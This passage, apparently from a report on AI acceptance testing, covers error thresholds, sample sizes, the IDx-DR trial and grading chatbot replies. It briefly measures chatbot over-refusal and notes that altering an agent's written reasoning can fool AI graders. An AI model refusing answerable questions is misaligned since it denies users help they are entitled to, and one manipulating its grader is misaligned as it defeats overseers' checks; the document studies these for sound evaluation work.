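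Expected cost can also justify software that misses more urgent messages than staff do. Suppose a rival product wrongly flagged only 3% of non-urgent messages, or 570 a year. With a weight of 20, its expected cost would equal the staff's at 88.1% sensitivity, where it would miss 19 more urgent messages a year but raise 380 fewer false alarms. Many people would refuse that trade even if they had accepted the weight of 20 in the abstract, so the office needs a sensitivity floor of 90% as well as the calculation.

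It also needs a limit on false alarms. At 91.9% sensitivity, the software would flag 2,819 messages a year, while the staff flag 1,850, so the same-day queue would grow by about half. If the repair teams can't handle that, the calculation no longer holds.

Software that exactly meets the threshold is only as good as the staff on the office's own scale. The benefit would have to come from the hours staff no longer spend sorting, after paying for the software. An office that mainly wanted to reduce missed messages would need a higher threshold. Missed messages were the problem given in the description, and at 91.9% the software would still miss 81 messages.

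### Minimums for subgroups

Suppose 100 of the 1,000 urgent messages come from tenants who write little English. The software catches 73 of these and 847 of the other 900, for a total of 920, or 92%. That is enough to pass if a miss counts as much as 50 false alarms. Suppose also that staff now catch 85 of the 100 and 815 of the 900.

| Urgent messages missed per year | Staff | Software |
|---|---|---|
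| Tenants who write little English (100 messages) | 15 | 27 |
| Other tenants (900 messages) | 85 | 53 |
| All tenants (1,000 messages) | 100 | 80 |

The total falls by 20, but misses nearly double for the tenants who write little English. This barely shows in the average because nine in ten of the messages come from other people. The smaller a group is, the worse its results can be without moving the average much.

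The remedy is to set a separate minimum for each group that matters. The office could require 85% for tenants who write little English, so that nobody is worse off than now, or it could require the same 92% for everyone. An 85% minimum is easier to meet, but by choosing it the office would accept the worse service these tenants already get. The office could also limit the gap between groups, but a supplier could meet that limit by making the software worse for everyone else, so it should only be used alongside a minimum. Discrimination law may narrow the choice, as a later section explains.

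Even results for each group can mislead if the tester looks at one characteristic at a time. Suppose the tester runs the melanoma detector on 400 patients with melanoma, 100 in each of four groups. It catches 98 of the older men and 98 of the younger women, but only 82 of the older women and 82 of the younger men. The results for men, women, older patients and younger patients are all 90%, so the problem shows only when the tester combines sex and age. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues see this danger in samples that match the population on each characteristic separately.

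An important subgroup can also be a type of message. If 20 of the urgent messages were about gas, the software could miss all 20 and still have a sensitivity of 98%. The office might reasonably set a separate threshold for gas messages, or use a simple rule that sends any message containing the word "gas" to a person. Nobody can set a threshold for every group, and small groups give uncertain results, which the next section covers. A practical starting point is the description of the use, which already names the people and dangers the office is worried about.

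### What a complete criterion states

"At least 92% sensitivity" is not yet something that two testers would check in the same way. Cuneo, Chun and Khanna (2026), in *AI-GRACE*, list seven things that what they call an assurance requirement should state. They wrote the list for AI agents, but it suits simpler software too. The housing office might fill it in like this:

| Element | The office's entry |
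|---|---|
| Claim | Working alone, the software sorts repair messages at least as well as staff, if one miss counts as 50 false alarms. |
| Test method | Run the software on past messages that the supplier has never seen. Two experienced employees label each message separately, and a third settles disagreements. |
| Acceptance criterion | Sensitivity of at least 92% overall and at least 85% for tenants who write little English. No more than 10% of non-urgent messages wrongly flagged. |
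| Population | Emails and web-form messages from the office's own tenants, from both winter and summer, with spelling mistakes left in. |
| Workload | Up to 300 messages a day, as in the coldest week of the year, with each one marked within ten minutes. |
| Version | The supplier's release number, the cut-off score for an urgent mark and any settings the office has changed. |
| Treatment of uncertainty | A rule, fixed before the test, on whether the measured rate or the lower end of its confidence interval must reach each minimum. |

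The version entry matters because moving the cut-off score changes both error rates. A supplier could pass the sensitivity test at one cut-off and the false-alarm test at another, and the office would receive software that had never passed both at the same cut-off. Workload matters because software that is accurate but takes six hours on a busy day would defeat the purpose of an urgent queue.

Cuneo and colleagues present their framework as a proposal and illustrate it with a fictional bank. They acknowledge that it still needs testing to see whether it improves decisions about deployment.

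Their seven elements do not include the reason for the number, although the framework traces each requirement to an objective, an obligation or a risk. The office should write the reason next to the criterion. Otherwise, a new manager who finds "92%" in a file two years later will not be able to tell that it depended on a weight of 50 and on one message in 20 being urgent.

### Are thresholds arbitrary?

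A sceptic could object that the calculation only makes a guess look scientific. Little changes between 91% and 92%. If the office tests the software on 1,000 urgent messages, the software will pass with 920 correct flags and fail with 919, although one message can't make the difference between good and bad software. The weight behind the threshold is just as inexact, because nobody can show that a miss is as bad as 50 false alarms rather than 45.

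Much of this is true. No fact makes 92% the right answer, and the decimal place in 91.9% comes from the arithmetic, not from knowing precisely how bad a miss is. Fraunhofer FOKUS's *Article 15*, a checklist from a German research institute, treats whether accuracy thresholds are suitable as a matter for judgement in context, unlike the items that an assessor can answer with yes or no.

Even if the office sets no threshold, it still weighs misses against false alarms when it decides whether to buy the software. Suppose the software has 93% sensitivity and wrongly flags 10% of non-urgent messages. By the formula above, it matches the staff only if a miss counts as about 32 false alarms. If the office considers only these two kinds of error, it acts as if a miss is at least that bad when it buys the software, and less bad when it turns the software down. Tenants can't argue with this judgement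 because nobody has written it down.

Stating the threshold in advance lets people challenge it. A tenants' group can ask why a miss counts as much as 50 false alarms, and an employee can object that the repair teams will never manage the extra visits. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues want developers to make these choices deliberately and to welcome disagreement about them. This only works if the office publishes its reasoning early enough for people to respond. Even a threshold fixed in advance can be a bad one, for example if an office that has seen the supplier's brochure sets its pass mark just below the advertised figure.

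The disagreement also matters less for some results than for others. If the software reached 96% sensitivity, it would do at least as well as the staff for anyone who thought a miss was as bad as 16 or more false alarms, so it would pass with a weight of either 20 or 50. At 93%, it would pass with a weight of 50 but fail with a weight of 20. If the office had not fixed the weight before the test, a manager who wanted the software could then choose 50 to make it pass.

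## Deciding from test data whether a threshold is met

The housing office still has to specify in its criterion whether the measured sensitivity or the lower end of the confidence interval must reach 92%. Suppose the software catches 94 of 100 urgent messages in a test. The measured sensitivity is above 92%, but with so few messages the true sensitivity could plausibly be 89%.

### The two wrong decisions

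Statisticians start from the assumption, called the null hypothesis, that the software is not good enough. Here, that means its true sensitivity, the share it would catch over an endless supply of messages like the office's, is 92% or lower. The office passes the software only if the test result would be very surprising under that assumption.

The office can still make the wrong decision by passing bad software, whose extra misses will affect tenants, or by rejecting good software and losing its benefit.

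The office can limit false passes by requiring the lower confidence bound, the bottom end of a confidence interval, to be above 92%. A one-sided 95% bound is above the true value no more than about 5% of the time, so software that isn't good enough has at most about a 5% chance of passing. Statistical power is the chance that software better than the threshold by a stated margin will pass.

The table compares three tests on software that should fail, with a true sensitivity of 90%, and on software that should pass, at 96%.

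| Test | Catches needed | Chance that the 90% software passes | Chance that the 96% software passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 urgent messages, score must reach 92% | 92 | 32% | 98% |
| 100 urgent messages, lower bound must exceed 92% | 97 | under 1% | 43% |
| 304 urgent messages, lower bound must exceed 92% | 288 | under 1% | 89% |

If the office went by the score alone, it would pass the bad software about one time in three. Requiring the lower bound to exceed 92% nearly eliminates that mistake. But with just 100 urgent messages, this rule also fails the good software more than half the time, and only a larger test would reduce both errors.

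A supplier could fairly complain that the lower-bound rule raises the pass mark to 94.7% (288 out of 304). Software with a true sensitivity of 93% would usually fail, even though it is slightly better than the office requires. The rule favours the current service whenever the evidence is unclear. That seems reasonable for an office whose staff already catch 90% of urgent messages, because a failed test leaves tenants no worse off. It is harder to defend where there is no current service, as in a district with no eye specialist, because demanding strong proof can leave people with no service.

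### How many messages the test needs

The usual formula for the number of urgent messages is:

*n* = [(*a* × √(*p*₀(1 − *p*₀)) + *b* × √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁))) / (*p*₁ − *p*₀)]²

Here *p*₀ is the threshold and *p*₁ is the true sensitivity that the software is expected to have. The values of *a* and *b* come from the normal distribution and depend on how much risk of each error the office accepts. They are 1.645 for 95% one-sided confidence and 1.282 for 90% power. With a threshold of 92% and an expected sensitivity of 96%, the formula gives:

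*n* = [(1.645 × 0.271 + 1.282 × 0.196) / 0.04]² ≈ 304

Only one message in 20 is urgent, so the office needs about 6,080 messages in all, or nearly four months' worth. Two employees have to label each of them.

The closer the software is to the threshold, the larger the test has to be.

| True sensitivity | Urgent messages needed | All messages needed | Time to collect them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 96% | 304 | about 6,100 | under 4 months |
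| 95% | 585 | about 11,700 | 7 months |
| 94% | 1,409 | about 28,200 | 17 months |
| 92.5% | about 24,600 | about 490,000 | nearly 25 years |

A supplier whose product barely meets the threshold has almost no chance of proving it. The office should therefore ask what sensitivity the supplier expects before it plans the test. If the supplier expects 93%, the office may as well skip the test.

The office has to draw its test messages from all the messages and label them afresh. Testing only on messages that staff have already marked urgent would spare the office from labelling thousands of routine ones, but it would leave out the urgent messages that staff missed, which the office is buying the software to catch.

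The formula also assumes each message is a separate test. If six tenants in one block report the same burst pipe, the software will probably get all six right or all six wrong. The usual correction multiplies *n* by 1 + (*m* − 1) × *r*, where *m* is the number of messages per incident and *r* measures, from 0 to 1, how strongly results within an incident agree. With two messages per incident and an *r* of 0.5, the office would need 456 urgent messages instead of 304. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a similar rule for software that reads eye photographs. According to Innolitics' *IDx-DR*, a web copy of an FDA decision, developers may not treat several samples from one patient as independent without justification.

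The office also set a minimum sensitivity of 85% for tenants who write little English. They send about a tenth of the urgent messages, so a test with 304 urgent messages would include about 30 of theirs. The software would have to catch at least 29 of those 30 for the lower bound to exceed 85%. Software with a true sensitivity of 92% for this group would do that only about 30% of the time.

If the office reversed the burden of proof and failed the software only when the test showed convincingly that it was below 85%, the software could pass by catching 22 of the 30 urgent messages, or 73%. The minimum was supposed to prevent that level of service. The office would do better to collect more messages from these tenants. About 179 urgent ones would give the test 90% power if the true figure is 92%. The office receives only about 100 a year, so it would have to search its archive or borrow messages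 from neighbouring offices.

**False alarms.** Reversing the burden makes more sense here. The supplier expects the software to flag 10% of non-urgent messages wrongly, which is also the office's limit. If that figure is right, no test of any size could show that the rate is below 10%. The office could instead fail the software only if the evidence showed that the rate exceeded the limit. Because the test would include nearly 5,800 non-urgent messages, the office would then tolerate a measured rate of up to about 10.7%, a small concession on the less serious error.

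### Proving that something rarely fails

Sometimes the requirement is so strict that testers allow no failures at all. If a system works correctly with probability *R*, the chance that it gets through *n* independent trials without a failure is *R* multiplied by itself *n* times. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for *n* gives:

*n* = ln(0.05) / ln(*R*)

If a system completes 299 trials without a failure, we can be 95% confident that it works at least 99% of the time. For 99.9%, the same confidence requires 2,995 trials without a failure. Dividing three by the number of failure-free trials gives approximately the highest failure rate still compatible with them at that confidence level.

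The rule often rejects systems that meet the threshold. A system that works 99.5% of the time, and so fails half as often as the limit allows, would pass 299 trials in a row only 22% of the time. Allowing one failure raises the number of trials required to 473.

The housing office receives about 20 urgent messages about gas each year. Even if the software caught all 20, the lower bound on its detection rate would be only 86%, and collecting 299 messages would take 15 years. Staff could write 300 gas messages themselves, but these would test only phrases that staff think of, and the dangerous message is probably worded in a way nobody would think of. The fixed rule for the word "gas" needs much less proof, although it would miss a message such as "a funny smell in the kitchen".

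A medical study had the same limitation. *AI-Assisted Triage for Diabetic Retinopathy Integrated into Routine Diabetes Care* tested eye-screening software called DAIRET on 1,051 patients. The software caught all 25 cases that needed a referral, none of which was severe, for a sensitivity of 100%. With so few cases, the lower limit of the 95% interval was 86.3%, so these results could not have shown that the software met a 90% threshold.

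Showing that a very rare harm is below a threshold can require an impractical amount of testing. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the research organisation RAND calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel to demonstrate their safety. The US then had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles driven. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars were no worse, they would have to cover 275 million miles without a single death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to do this. Showing that the cars were 20% safer than human drivers, with 80% power, would take about 11 billion miles, or 500 years for the same fleet.

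The cars' software would change many times before such a test ended. Developers therefore have to rely partly on more frequent events, such as minor crashes, and on simulations, and they have to argue that these substitutes predict deaths. The only other source of evidence is the cars' record after release, which a later section covers.

### Passing several criteria at once

Suppose the office sets five criteria and gives each test 90% power. If the results are independent, suitable software will pass all five only 59% of the time (0.9⁵), so the office would reject it about two times in five.

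For a good product to have a 90% chance of passing all five criteria, each test needs about 98% power. The main sensitivity test would then require about 447 urgent messages instead of 304. Requiring all five doesn't increase the risk of a false pass, since software that falls short on one criterion still has at most a 5% chance of passing that one. But each added criterion makes a good product more likely to fail unless the tests are larger, so an office should hesitate to add a criterion if it wouldn't reject a product for failing it.

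### The IDx-DR trial

One of the best-documented tests of an AI system against thresholds set beforehand is the trial of IDx-DR, which checks people with diabetes for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that can cause blindness. The system examines four photographs of a patient's eyes and reports whether the disease is more than mild, without a doctor reading the images. *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) describes the trial, which enrolled 900 people with diabetes and no known retinopathy at ten US primary care sites in the first seven months of 2017.

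Clinic staff who had never photographed an eye took the pictures after four hours of training. If the software rejected the images after three attempts, staff widened the patient's pupils with eye drops and tried up to three more times. A certified photographer then took wider, three-dimensional photographs and a scan of the retina. Three expert readers in Wisconsin graded the photographs by majority vote, and their grades served as the correct answers.

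IDx, which made the software, funded the trial, and the lead author was an IDx director and shareholder. The trial had strong protections against interference. A separate company locked the software beforehand and denied IDx access to both the software and the results until the data were final. The expert readers and the statisticians could not see the software's answers, and nobody analysed the results partway through.

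Of the 900 people, 892 completed the procedures. Of those, 40 had no complete expert grade, and the software gave no result for another 33 because of poor images, which left 819.

| | Patients | Correct results | Adjusted rate (95% interval) | Stated target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than mild disease (sensitivity) | 198 | 173 | 87.2% (81.8% to 91.2%) | 85% |
| No disease or mild disease (specificity) | 621 | 556 | 90.7% (88.3% to 92.7%) | 82.5% |

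The rates differ slightly from the raw shares, 87.4% and 89.5%, because they come from a statistical model. The trial recruited extra patients with high blood sugar to find enough people with the disease, and the model corrected the specificity for this.

#### How it passed with a lower bound below 85%

The abstract describes the result as exceeding "superiority endpoints" of 85% and 82.5%. But the lower end of the interval for sensitivity is 81.8%, so the trial didn't show that the true value was above 85%. IDx-DR would have failed under the housing office's rule with a threshold of 85%.

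According to the paper's methods, the null hypotheses were a sensitivity of 75% and a specificity of 77.5%. The figures of 85% and 82.5% were the alternatives, *p*₁ in the formula above. The trial allowed a one-sided error of 2.5% on each test, so it would succeed if the lower ends of the 95% intervals for sensitivity and specificity were above 75% and 77.5% respectively. The lower ends were 81.8% and 88.3%, so the trial succeeded.

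The planned sample sizes confirm this reading. With *a* set to 1.96 for the stricter error limit, the formula gives 149 patients with the disease at 85% power and 682 without it at 90% power, the same numbers the trial planned for. With these numbers, a system that exactly matched the targets would have had about a 77% chance of passing both tests. The trial ended up with more patients with the disease than planned and fewer without it.

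Abràmoff and colleagues ran a valid test and IDx-DR passed it, but the test showed only that sensitivity was above 75%. The measured sensitivity was above 85%, which is much weaker evidence than a test showing that the true sensitivity was above 85%. If the true sensitivity was 87.2%, showing that it exceeded 85% with the same error limit and 90% power would have required about 2,600 patients with the disease instead of 198. The specificity result was strong enough to meet the higher figure too.

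A minimum of 75% may still have been reasonable. Earlier studies cited in the paper found that eye specialists using a standard examination caught 33%, 34% and 73% of cases judged by the same grading scale. The comparison is loose because the patients were different, but it suggests that the software was at least as good as the examination many patients would otherwise have had. In April 2018, IDx-DR became the first AI system in any field of medicine that the FDA authorised to make a diagnosis without a clinician interpreting the result.

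The labelling of the figures has caused more confusion than the decision. The FDA summary that Innolitics reproduces calls 85% and 82.5% "performance thresholds" and says they reflected expected enrolment as well as regulatory requirements. The number of patients a company can recruit is a reason to choose a sample size, but has no bearing on how many missed cases a clinic can accept. *Diagnostic Accuracy and Real-Life Advantages of the MONA.health Artificial Intelligence Software*, a study of a different product, calls the same two figures "predefined superiority thresholds". Another eye-screening system, AEYE-DS, met its thresholds in the stricter sense. Its lower bounds were 83.3% for sensitivity and 88.2% for specificity, above the thresholds of 82% and 87% that Innolitics lists.

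#### Patients without a result

Leaving out 73 patients could have made the software look more accurate than it was. Abràmoff and colleagues therefore ran a worst-case analysis that assumed the software was wrong about all 40 patients without a complete expert grade. Sensitivity fell to 80.7% (interval 76.7% to 84.2%) and specificity to 89.8%. Both lower bounds were still above the null values, so the trial would still have passed. More developers should use this severe check.

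The analysis excluded the 33 patients whose images the software rejected, ten of whom had more than mild disease. Counting those ten as missed cases would lower the raw sensitivity from 87.4% to 83.2%. Counting them as detected, on the grounds that a clinic should refer anyone without a result, would raise it to 88.0%. Either way the effect is modest, because the software produced a result for 96% of the patients with an expert grade.

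### From the laboratory to the clinic

An almost identical version of IDx-DR had reached a sensitivity of 97% on a laboratory set of images. Part of the drop to 87.2% came from harder conditions in the trial, which enrolled patients as they came and had newly trained clinic staff take the photographs. The standard for a correct answer was also stricter. In the laboratory, the 97% measured agreement with experts who graded the same flat images that the software used. In the trial, the experts had photographs covering more than twice as much of the retina, so they could see disease outside the software's view.

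In a Dutch study, IDx-DR's sensitivity for disease needing referral was 91% under one set of grading criteria and 68% under another, according to *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in the Diagnosis and Management*, a review of the field. A sensitivity threshold is therefore meaningless unless it specifies which criteria define a correct answer.

#### When the software cannot read the images

Field studies have found many more patients without a result than the 2018 trial did. *Customizing AI‐based screening with real‐world data* (Poschkamp, Kantz and colleagues, 2025) covers 1,716 patients screened with IDx-DR at a German diabetes hospital, where staff did not widen pupils. A third had no result, mostly because the software rejected their images. Sensitivity was 90.2% among patients with a result and 52.7% among all patients.

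The lower figure counts every patient without a result as a miss. Of the 313 patients with more than mild disease, IDx-DR flagged 165, missed 18 and gave no result for 130. If the hospital sent everyone without a result to a specialist, 295 of the 313 would be seen, or 94%. That would mean 900 referrals, more than half of all the patients. A hospital that took "no result" to mean "nothing wrong" would catch only the 165. The software is the same in both cases, so a criterion has to specify what happens to patients the software can't assess.

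*Real-world performance of the AI diagnostic system IDx-DR* (Hunfeld, Tayar and colleagues, 2026) covers the same hospital over an overlapping period, so its results are not independent confirmation. IDx-DR gave a result for 63% of patients, and for only 32% of those whose pupils were narrower than 3 millimetres. Staff were not allowed to retake rejected images. The software rejected 47% of one medical student's image sets on the first day and none on the fourth, but 19% after a break of more than six months. A test run by experienced staff may therefore overstate how well a new clinic will do in its first week.

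Software that accepts nearly every image can still miss disease. In *Real-World Evaluation of AI-Driven Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Public Health Settings*, a study at an Indian community health centre, the software accepted 99.5% of images, including nearly all those that human graders considered unreadable. Its sensitivity was 78.9% for disease needing referral and only 26.5% for swelling at the centre of the retina.

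Overall averages can hide these failures. *From validation to public health impact* cites a pooled analysis of 34 real-world studies that found a sensitivity of 94% and a specificity of 89%, but these figures exclude images the systems could not grade.

#### Comparing products on the same patients

Two large studies compared several products on images that were new to all of them. In *Multicenter, Head-to-Head, Real-World Validation Study*, Lee, Yanagihara and colleagues (2021) ran seven systems, all already in clinical use or with regulatory approval, on images from 23,724 US veterans. The systems' sensitivity ranged from 51% to 86% when measured against the original human grades. The veterans' health service refers patients with even mild retinopathy, which is a harder target than the one IDx-DR was built for, but the companies knew the target in advance. Image quality again depended on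 local practice. About 16% of screening visits in Seattle produced unreadable images, compared with 2.5% in Atlanta, where staff routinely widened patients' pupils.

Results were better in England. *Automated retinal image analysis systems to triage for grading of diabetic retinopathy* (Rudnicka, Shakespeare and colleagues, 2025) tested eight systems on about 200,000 screening visits in north-east London. The systems' sensitivity ranged from 83.7% to 98.7% for disease needing referral and was at least 95.8% for the most advanced form. The researchers had calculated beforehand how many visits they needed to compare lower confidence bounds between ethnic groups for that rare, advanced form.

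More than 24,000 cases needed referral, so the confidence intervals for sensitivity were narrow and chance had little effect on the results. The MONA system's interval was 83.7% to 84.7%, clearly below the 85% that the screening programme expects of human graders. The system had a sensitivity of 100% in the separate MONA study mentioned above, but one experienced nurse took all the photographs in that study.

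The programme also expects human graders to have a specificity above 80%. Only one of the eight systems, Remidio, exceeded both figures, with a sensitivity of 87.0% and a specificity of 80.9%. The most sensitive system wrongly flagged 69.5% of the patients who didn't need a referral. False alarms matter less here because Rudnicka and colleagues intended the software for a first sort, with people still grading everyone it flagged. A false alarm would then take up a grader's time but wouldn't send anyone to hospital.

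Companies could decline to take part in either comparison, and most did. Five of 23 completed the American study and eight of 25 joined the English one. The maker of IDx-DR was invited to both but is in neither set of results. Companies that expected to do badly had good reason to stay away, so the products left out may be worse than those compared.

### What makes a pass void

All the calculations above assume that someone finalized the threshold, the software and the test before seeing any results. If a manager sees a score of 91% and then lowers the requirement to 90%, the 5% limit on false passes no longer applies.

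Running many tests and reporting the best one has a similar effect. Suppose a supplier tests five versions, each with a true sensitivity of exactly 92%, on separate sets of messages. Each version has a 5% chance of passing, so the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%. If the office hears only about the version that passed, it will think the chance was 5%.

Choosing the cut-off score on the test data is a subtler version of the same mistake. The German study by Poschkamp and colleagues also included RetCAD, a rival system that gives each patient a severity score. At the manufacturer's setting, it caught 70.4% of cases of more than mild disease. The researchers lowered the cut-off to suit their patients, and sensitivity rose to 93.6%, while specificity fell from 93.9% to 69.1%. They disclosed this and warned that other populations might need a different setting. But they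 chose the cut-off and measured its performance on the same patients, so the 93.6% is probably somewhat too high. This result would not count as a pass, but it is a good reason to test the new cut-off on new patients.

It can be hard to say whether an analysis added later counts as fixed in advance. ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *A Multi-center Study to Evaluate Performance of an Automated Device*, a copy of the IDx-DR trial's registry entry, records that the company amended the protocol in 2023 to add an analysis of swelling at the centre of the retina. The definition of a correct answer dated from the first version of the protocol, which is reassuring. But the 2018 paper had already reported how many of the patients with swelling the software flagged, so anyone who set a pass mark in 2023 could have looked up that result first.

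Leaked test data can make a pass invalid even when everyone acts in good faith. Suppose the housing office's supplier trained its software on 152 of the 304 urgent test messages, perhaps because the office had sent them for a demonstration. The software gets all of those right because it was trained on the answers. If it catches 90% of new messages, it will catch about 137 of the other 152. Its total will be 289, one more than it needs to pass, although it is no better than the staff.

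Removing exact copies does not fully solve this. If a tenant wrote three times about the same leaking boiler, and one message was in the training data, the other two are no longer a fair test. The office should keep all messages about one incident together, either in the training data or in the test data, as with one patient's photographs in the melanoma test.

The precautions in the eye studies were more thorough. In the American comparison, Lee and colleagues had each company send a computer with its locked software installed, ran the software offline and erased the computer afterwards. The housing office already plans to use messages the supplier has never seen, and it can run the software itself at little cost.

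If the software fails, the supplier will want to fix it and try again. The office can allow that, but the old messages are now training material, even if the supplier learned only which kinds the software had missed. A fair second attempt needs 304 new urgent messages, which will take the office nearly four months to collect. The office should also limit the number of attempts, because software that isn't good enough has up to a 5% chance of passing each time.

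## Testing chatbots and AI agents against thresholds

The housing office's sorting software could give only two answers, so testers could compare each answer with a label and count the mistakes. Suppose the supplier now offers a chatbot that answers tenants' questions about repairs, and an AI agent that books the repairs. The office can still set thresholds, but it first has to decide what counts as a mistake.

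### Answers with no single right version

Suppose a tenant tells a chatbot that water is coming through the kitchen ceiling. A good reply might begin with the emergency phone number, instructions for turning off the water, or a question about whether the leak is near a light. A program that compares replies word for word with a reference answer would fail most good replies, but one that counts shared words could pass a reply with the wrong phone number.

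The *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026), voluntary guidance from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), suggests splitting a long reply into separate claims and checking each one. If a reply makes five claims and four are accurate, its precision is 80%. If the reference answer contains eight claims and the reply covers only those four, its completeness is 50%. The office needs both measures because a chatbot that says very little can have perfect precision.

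These scores still treat every claim as equally important. The AI Verify Foundation's *Assurance Pilot Main Report* (2025) gives the example of a colonoscopy summary, which could be unacceptable if the number of polyps is wrong or missing. It also warns that a "faithfulness" score can mean either that the source documents support a reply or only that they don't contradict it. If no office document mentions vouchers, a chatbot that invents a £50 voucher for late repairs would fail on the first meaning and pass on the second.

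The office would therefore do better to check replies against a few specific conditions than to give them a general score for quality. For example, a reply fails if it leaves out the emergency number when someone could be in danger, or if it promises something the office doesn't offer. Two employees are much more likely to agree on whether a reply meets these conditions than on whether it is "helpful".

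### How grading errors distort the result

Reading thousands of replies takes people a long time, so developers often have another AI model grade them. Human and AI graders both make mistakes, which can badly distort a pass rate when bad replies are rare.

Suppose 20 of the chatbot's 1,000 test replies, or 2%, are bad. The grader catches 90% of the bad replies (18) but wrongly flags 5% of the 980 good ones (49), so it reports 67 bad replies, or 6.7%. If the office's limit is 3%, the chatbot will fail because of the grader's mistakes. Even a chatbot with no bad replies would fail, with a reported rate of 5%.

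The office can correct for this if it knows how often the grader is wrong. Let *c* be the share of bad replies that the grader catches and *f* the share of good replies that it wrongly flags. Then:

reported rate = true rate × *c* + (1 − true rate) × *f*

Rearranging gives:

true rate = (reported rate − *f*) / (*c* − *f*)

Here the corrected rate is (0.067 − 0.05) / (0.90 − 0.05) = 0.017 / 0.85 = 0.02, or 2%. Epidemiologists use the same correction to estimate how common a disease is when the test for it is imperfect.

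The estimated true rate depends heavily on *f*. If the grader flags 6% of good replies, a reported rate of 6.7% means a true rate of 0.8%. If it flags 4%, the true rate is 3.1% and the chatbot should fail. To estimate *f* to within one percentage point, the office would need people to check the grader's verdicts on about 1,800 good replies. *c* matters less here, since lowering it from 90% to 80% raises the estimate only from 2% to 2.3%.

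The correction removes the bias but can't restore the lost precision. Even if the office knew both error rates exactly, it would learn about as much from 1,000 replies marked by this grader as from 230 marked perfectly.

A lenient grader causes the opposite problem, a reported rate that is too low. If it catches 60% of bad replies and wrongly flags 1% of good ones, a chatbot with 5% bad replies will have a reported rate just under 4%. Having staff recheck only the flagged replies would remove the false alarms but leave the misses. In the original example, staff would confirm 18 bad replies and miss the other two. A random check of 100 unflagged replies would miss both about 80% of the time.

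The office should also measure the grader's errors on replies from the chatbot under test. IMDA warns that AI graders can favour longer answers, so error rates measured on one chatbot's short replies may not apply to another's longer ones. Sudjianto, Zhang and colleagues propose a more elaborate method for banks in *Human-Calibrated Automated Testing and Validation of Generative Language Models*, which adjusts automated grades to human judgements in two stages.

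Research on AI agents gives more reason for caution about AI graders. Richard and colleagues cite evidence that rewording a grader's instructions without changing their meaning can change its verdict. They also cite work by Khalifa and colleagues in which altering an agent's written reasoning, but not its actions, raised the grader's false-positive rate by up to 90%. They conclude that AI graders are better suited to exploration and sorting than to certification, which is a sensible rule for military systems. For a repairs chatbot, a grader that people have checked on a large sample is probably good enough for most criteria, though people should still read every reply about gas.

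### Different answers to the same question

A chatbot can answer the same question well one time and badly the next. Suppose the office asks 100 questions once each and gets 90 good replies. Every question might have a 90% chance of a good reply, or 90 questions might always get one and the other ten never do. The office can't tell which from a single run. If it asks each question five times, about 59 questions will get five good replies in the first case, and 90 will in the second. The second problem is easier to fix because the office can see which ten questions to work on.

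Repeating a question gives less information than asking a new one, so the correction for several tenants reporting one burst pipe applies here too. If results for the same question agree fairly strongly (an *r* of 0.5), 100 questions asked ten times each give about as much information as 182 different questions asked once each, rather than 1,000.

IMDA recommends looking at the average, lowest and highest scores across runs. When money is short, it suggests repeating only a small set of prompts, such as those with borderline results. Repeating borderline prompts is a good way to find faults, but it can't measure the overall failure rate. The acceptance criterion also has to specify which score counts. An average may be fine for questions about opening hours, but the office might require a safe reply in every run for advice about gas leaks.

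### Singapore's pilot and guidance

The AI Verify Foundation, a non-profit subsidiary of IMDA, started the Global AI Assurance Pilot in February 2025 to learn how organisations test such applications. It brought together 17 organisations that had deployed or were about to deploy generative AI, including banks, hospitals and Changi Airport, and 16 specialist testing firms. Sixteen of the applications were live, though seven of those were in beta or open only to selected users. Most served an organisation's own staff and had a person in the workflow. Only three used AI to direct an agent's work, so the pilot is more informative about chatbots and summaries than about agents.

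Accuracy was the most common concern, followed by compliance with rules for the particular use and by harmful content. The measures varied widely. Changi Airport's testers looked at how often its chatbot refused questions it should have answered, while a recruitment tool's testers compared outcomes by sex and race. Only five of the 17 cases used standard benchmarks. Simulated scenarios, data specific to the use and deliberate attacks were all more common.

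Test data was the main difficulty, reported in 13 of the 17 cases. Confidentiality restricted testing in five cases, and testers struggled to get repeatable results in three. Most testers ran only a few hundred test cases, partly because they had spent so much time deciding what to test.

At Changi General Hospital, the firm Softserve tested software that summarises medical reports and recommends follow-up. Softserve compared the facts the software extracted with those established by a human expert. It then used an ordinary program to run the extracted facts through the medical guideline's decision tree, and checked the software's recommendation against the result. This reduced the need for an AI grader and helped show whether a bad recommendation came from a wrong fact or from wrong reasoning.

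The organisers didn't ask for the test results, so the AI Verify Foundation's report can't show how many applications were good enough or whether the testers missed serious faults. The pilot also didn't establish that different testers would agree. Two firms tested the airport's chatbot, but one attacked it and the other simulated ordinary travellers. The AI Verify Foundation's *What's next?* reports that participants wanted standards that would lead two testers of the same system to the same outcome. The pilot's successor opened in July 2025, and OECD's *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* (2026) describes it as ongoing.

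IMDA drew on the pilot for its starter kit, published in January 2026. In the kit, IMDA tells organisations to set thresholds before testing and to allow no failures at all for the worst harms, such as content that facilitates terrorism. IMDA also warns that an application with 99% accuracy may be unacceptable if the remaining 1% of answers are dangerous. Litmus, a Singapore government testing service, follows a similar approach. Its default threshold is 95% safe responses, which would allow 80 unsafe ones if an agency used all 1,600 of its prompts. However, even one failure on a high-stakes topic requires investigation.

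The kit is weaker on sample sizes. It suggests at least 30 to 50 prompts for a narrow topic, but 50 prompts without a failure are still compatible with a failure rate of almost 6%. It also repeats the pilot report's mistaken claim that about 10,000 prompts are enough to detect a 0.01% failure rate with 99.99% confidence. The formula for failure-free trials gives about 92,000. At that rate, the chance of seeing at least one failure in 10,000 prompts is only 63%.

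IMDA also allows organisations to relax a threshold after testing if the failures are minor and they document the change. Documenting the change is better than making it quietly, but it doesn't restore the protection against false passes that comes from fixing a threshold in advance. It would be more honest to record a failure and a separate decision to accept it. The kit leaves methods for testing agents to future versions, although the AI Verify Foundation's *Resource Library* lists a separate governance framework for agents, updated in May 2026.

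### Agents that work in many steps

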